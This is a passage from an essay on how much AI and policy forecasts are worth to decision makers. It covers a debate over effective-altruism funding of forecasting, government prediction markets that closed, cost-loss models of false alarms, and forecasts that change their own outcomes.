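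How much people would lose from a pause is also uncertain. In an earlier paper, Jones weighed faster economic growth from AI against a one-time risk that AI would kill everyone, and found that people might accept fairly large risks if AI also helped them live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends that model by adding the option to pause deployment to work on safety, and by letting the economy grow without AI. That growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people give up less by waiting.

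The value of a pause depends even more on what other countries do. If foreign laboratories would reach the milestone soon afterwards, so that the pause averted only 15 percent of the loss, the action threshold for a pause would rise from 30 percent to 100 percent, and no forecast of the date could justify it. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how timelines would change under different policies, because the probability of an event is little guide to whether a given action would change it. For a pause, ministers would need at least two forecasts, one in which only their own country stops and one in which its main rivals stop too.

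Governments could also make a pause less of an all-or-nothing decision. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI systems, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits. If officials could tighten those limits gradually, they could respond to a modest change in the forecast with a modest change in policy. The law would still have to be in force before the milestone arrived.

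## Whether decision makers use forecasts

The forecast of 0.1 or 0.5 was worth $5 million to the laboratory only because its managers were sure to act on it. If there's a 10 percent chance that they will read, believe and act on it, the forecast is worth $500,000. Doubling that chance would add as much value as doubling what the forecast is worth to managers who use it.

US officials act on hurricane forecasts, and Indian farmers acted on a monsoon forecast that was new to them. There is much less evidence that anyone acts on forecasts about AI and world politics. In 2026, forecasters argued in public over whether charities should keep paying for such forecasts.

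### A hundred million dollars

Marcus Abramovitch, who ranked first on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, called on funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, to stop paying for forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it with no tangible results. Work on other causes has produced results such as hens no longer kept in cages and roughly 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. He argued that if forecasts were useful, most of the money would have gone to teams answering important questions rather than to platforms and tools. He suspects that forecasting keeps its funding because it's fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

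Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote a long reply. He declared his interest at the start, and by Abramovitch's account the institute has received tens of millions of dollars. Rosenberg gave several examples of influence:

- The institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards to add as their models become more capable.
- Its 2022 tournament helped inspire a program at the funder Coefficient Giving that pays for better AI benchmarks.
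- Its staff have briefed the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's science department, and have advised senior US national security officials.

Rosenberg said he couldn't publish most of the details, although the institute had shown case studies to its funders. The funders may therefore have good evidence, but outsiders mostly have to rely on his account.

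The benchmark program is the easiest example to check. The tournament's participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's effects had little to do with those benchmarks. Both findings were reasons to fund better benchmarks. The participants underestimated how quickly AI would master several tests, but faster progress only strengthened the case for new ones. Rosenberg didn't estimate whether the program did more good than whatever Coefficient Giving would have funded instead.

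The company policies are a weaker example. One critic replied that the policies weren't very good, and that superforecasters, who tend to think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, might have made them worse. Rosenberg answered that the work was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists roughly agree. But the critic was right that a forecast can influence a decision without improving it, and this applies to all of these examples.

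Abramovitch's comparison with malaria charities is somewhat unfair, because one-off decisions rarely leave evidence like the death counts those charities can use. Rosenberg prefers to compare his institute with think tanks, whose effects are also hard to measure. That comparison doesn't settle much either, because he has been disappointed by most attempts to evaluate them. He also admitted that the effect of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it".

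A few funders use forecasts openly. GiveWell (2025), which recommends health charities, collected forecasts of how far the United States would cut foreign aid. The forecasters were 11 outside experts, 25 superforecasters, GiveWell's own researchers and Metaculus users. GiveWell concluded that large cuts to health aid were plausible and that future changes were hard to forecast with any confidence. It treated the forecasts as one input among many, so it is hard to tell which grants, if any, they changed.

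### Counting the spending that forecasts inform

Eva Vivalt, who works unpaid on a platform for forecasting the results of social science research, suggested a way to make the argument more concrete. Forecasters could pool the projects they can't discuss publicly and make rough estimates of their effects. She was confident that the organizations and governments interested in forecasts spend more than $100 billion a year between them. For each one, she would ask what share of the spending forecasts inform, and how much difference they make to that share. The annual value is then

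spending × share informed × improvement in what that spending achieves.

If forecasts informed 1 percent of $100 billion and made that part 1 percent more effective, they would be worth $10 million a year and would repay $100 million in ten years. If they made it only 0.1 percent more effective, repaying the $100 million would take a century.

Abramovitch distrusts estimates that multiply a small percentage by a big number. Vivalt replied that the share of spending that forecasts inform is part of a real budget, so an organization could find it by tracking which of its programs use forecasts. How much forecasts improve decisions is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the organization would have done without them. A randomized trial could show this, and Vivalt was working on one, though she didn't know of any that had been completed. Officials could also write down what they plan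 to do before they see a forecast, which would be cheaper than a trial. The Indian farmers did something similar when they used beans to show when they expected the rains.

Vivalt also thinks the vast majority of organizations interested in forecasting won't do anything substantive with it. The history of governments' own forecasting platforms supports this view.

### What became of the government platforms

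In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points on events such as a North Korean nuclear test. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market's funding expired in 2020. One interviewee estimated that analysts had cited it in 10 to 20 finished reports in total, or one or two a year.

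The US intelligence community's prediction market may have been more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports, but this is disputed. In the study that compared them, five outside analysts gave their own forecasts and then had to infer probabilities on the same questions from the wording of the reports. Mandel (2019) rejected the study's conclusion as premature in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*.

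*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 US government forecasting programs that began between 1994 and 2021. Eleven had shut down by the time the paper was written, and the prediction market had also lost its funding. Many were research projects, which agencies don't expect to run forever, so the closures alone prove little, but agencies also seldom turned the results into a permanent service.

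One of the two survivors was INFER, a public platform meant to support US policy. Its founders believed that every major government decision should draw on crowd forecasts, according to INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022). INFER became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024, and in May 2025 RAND still wanted it to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The initiative has since closed, but RAND keeps a read-only archive that includes 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people. The only remaining survivor is the Political Instability Task Force, which mostly uses statistical models rather than crowds.

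Ciocca and colleagues cited Britain's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as proof that a government could do better. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had joined in its first year, and that about 200 of them forecast regularly. It was still active in February 2023, when INFER (2023) announced that the two platforms would compare forecasts on science and technology. In August 2024, the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier of crowd forecasting software. A former adviser at the UK Treasury has since written that the government closed its internal market. There seems to have been no public announcement.

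### Why officials didn't use them

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about how to turn forecasting projects into permanent programs, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each one implied.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts | 60% |
| Decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
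| People not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of using the platform | 8% |
| Distrust of methods people couldn't follow | 8% |

One interviewee said that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. That is true for any policy whose action threshold lies outside that range, such as a cheap testing agency with a threshold of 2 percent, but not for the pause in AI development with a threshold of 30 percent. Another interviewee complained that forecasting tools made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful".

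Many of the interviewees thought that a single senior official who asked to see the forecasts could solve much of the problem, because analysts would then have a reason to include them. Sixty percent also favored requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would treat such a requirement as a formality. Samotin and colleagues found many of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so officials in general may be even less interested in forecasts than the interviewees were.

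The former Treasury adviser, who now runs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, gives a similar account of British government. Forecasters spend weeks defining a question precisely, but senior officials often don't know which risks to ask about. People who built AI forecasting tools for officials told the adviser that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

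A forecast also has to get through clearance, the process by which officials check advice before it reaches a minister. The adviser had worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and expects a private office to send back a document containing a raw percentage as too technical. However, most of the officials and analysts Ciocca and colleagues asked in Washington preferred percentages to phrases. Official US guidance allows "likely" to mean anything from 55 to 80 percent. The adviser and the American interviewees may have worked with different kinds of politicians and officials.

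The adviser thinks that decision makers hardly care about small gains in accuracy, and that numbers help mainly by exposing disagreement. Suppose two ministers both say there is "a real chance" of a dangerous AI milestone, and a precaution is worth taking if the chance is above 20 percent. If one means 10 percent and the other means 50, they disagree about whether to act, but may leave the meeting without noticing. Asking them for numbers would reveal the disagreement even if both numbers were poor forecasts.

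This would favor spending more on training officials and less on platforms. The adviser has an interest in that conclusion, because the team that trains 50,000 British policy officials wanted workshops and the adviser could not get funding for them. But the argument fits the American interviews well. The adviser also says that organizations in the effective altruism movement, which has funded a lot of forecasting, struggle to use it in their own decisions.

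### When false alarms cost trust

People may also ignore a forecast because earlier warnings were false alarms. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* adds this reaction to the cost-loss model. In its version of the fable, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help the shepherd boy, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is 60/600, or 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10 percent likely. But many of his shouts would then be false alarms, and the villagers would stop coming.

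Let w be the warning threshold, which is the probability above which the forecaster issues a warning. Roulston and Smith's simplest assumption is that the share of warnings people act on is also w. People would act on only 10 percent of the warnings from a forecaster who warns at 10 percent, and on 60 percent of those from one who waits for 60 percent. If all forecast probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, the average cost per dollar of potential loss is

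1/2 + a × w × (1 − w) − w × (1 − w²)/2,

where a is the cost-loss ratio. The first term is the expected loss if nobody ever acts, the second is the cost of the precautions people take, and the third is the loss they avert. The total is lowest when

w = [2a + √(4a² − 6a + 3)]/3.

When precautions are very cheap, a is close to zero and the best threshold is about 58 percent (1/√3). With the villagers' ratio of 0.1, it's about 59 percent.

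| Boy's policy | Share of warnings villagers act on | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never warn | – | $300 |
| Warn above 10 percent | 10% | $276 |
| Warn above 59 percent | 59% | $199 |
| Warn above 10 percent | 100% | $57 |

Raising the threshold saves $77, even though the boy keeps quiet about many wolves. Getting the villagers to respond to every warning would save $219 without any improvement in his forecasts.

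Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings, which looks far too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule. Roulston and Smith suggest that public mistrust could justify it, but they find that such a high threshold brings little benefit for rare events, because forecast probabilities hardly ever get that high. If people were intolerant enough of false alarms to make 60 percent the best threshold for a rare event, using it would cut costs by less than 5 percent. The largest savings, of more than 50 percent, come when events are common, precautions are very cheap and people are only slightly put off by false alarms, in which case the best threshold is about 30 percent. Nobody knows how compliance depends on false alarms, so the 58 percent shouldn't be taken as a rule for AI warnings.

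### Naming a scenario after an early year

Some readers of *AI 2027* worried that its title would turn out to be a false warning. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was about 2031. One author has explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. When Kokotajlo changed his mind, they had a nearly final draft, and moving all the dates would have been a lot of work. The others thought 2027 was plausible enough.

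A critic of the scenario said that if 2027 passed uneventfully, many people would dismiss the forecasters as tech enthusiasts who are always wrong. The critic would have set the scenario between 2028 and 2030. Another reader thought it could be more responsible to warn people about a serious danger that might come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

The standard cost-loss model supports the second reader, because a cheap precaution is worth taking even at a probability well below one half. The critic's worry matters if the forecasters will need people to listen again. Suppose there's a 20 percent chance that a dangerous milestone arrives in 2027. If it doesn't, the forecasters will issue a second warning for 2030, when the chance will be 50 percent. Officials have a 60 percent chance of acting on a warning they trust.

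With the early warning, officials are prepared for a 2027 arrival 12 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.6). But there's an 80 percent chance that the warning looks like a false alarm. If that lowers the chance that officials act on the second warning from 60 to 30 percent, they will fail to prepare for a 2030 arrival an extra 12 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3), which cancels out the benefit. So, leaving aside the cost of precautions, the early warning is worth giving unless a false alarm would more than halve the chance that officials act next time.

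Forecasters can protect some of that trust by making the probability as prominent as the year. Toby Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Many people will still remember only the earlier date. The critics may have worried too much in this case, because the AI Futures Project's November forecast again gave 2027 as a likely year for AI that can take over AI research.

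### Forecasts that change the outcome

In May 2025, the month after *AI 2027* came out, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well.

A politician who believes that superhuman AI is two years away could try to slow AI development everywhere or to make sure his own country builds it first. No public evidence shows that the scenario pushed US policy in either direction. The effect on individuals is easier to see. Rosenberg points out that 80,000 Hours uses AI timelines in its career advice, and that Dario Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" informs much of Anthropic's work.

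Sarma and colleagues describe how AI forecasts can change the progress they predict. Predictions of fast progress attract money and talent, which may speed up development, but they may also make regulation seem more urgent. Predictions of slow progress may discourage investment or make people complacent. A well-known example of a forecast influencing its own outcome is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. Chip companies then planned around that rate because any company that progressed more slowly would fall behind its competitors. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An AI laboratory that orders more computing power because it expects rapid progress could likewise help bring that progress about.

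When a forecast changes the outcome, its accuracy can be a poor measure of its value. Suppose forecasters publish the probability that a dangerous milestone will arrive by 2029, and people react in one of three ways.

| Published probability | Reaction | Probability after the reaction | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Laboratories keep to their present pace | 30% | 0.21 |
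| 70% | Laboratories race each other | 70% | 0.21 |
| 70% | Governments slow development | 20% | 0.41 |

The forecasts in the first two rows are perfectly calibrated and have the same expected score. But if the milestone would cause a loss of $1 trillion, the race increases the expected loss by $400 billion. The forecast in the third row has a very poor score but leads to the smallest expected loss. It is the most valuable of the three if slowing development costs less than the $100 billion it saves compared with the first row.

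A forecaster who knows that reactions to her forecast can change the outcome might be tempted to publish whatever number would have the best effect. That would fail Allan Murphy's test of consistency, which requires a forecast to match the forecaster's real judgment, and people who found out would have good reason to ignore her next forecast. She can avoid the problem by publishing a separate probability for each reaction, such as 30 percent if the present pace continues, 70 percent if a race begins and 20 percent if governments step in. Ministers deciding whether to pause AI development need these conditional forecasts anyway.

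At most one of those three forecasts can be scored, because only one of the reactions will happen. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. If governments slowed development and nothing dramatic happened in 2027, the project's forecasts would be neither right nor wrong, but the public might well remember them as another false alarm.
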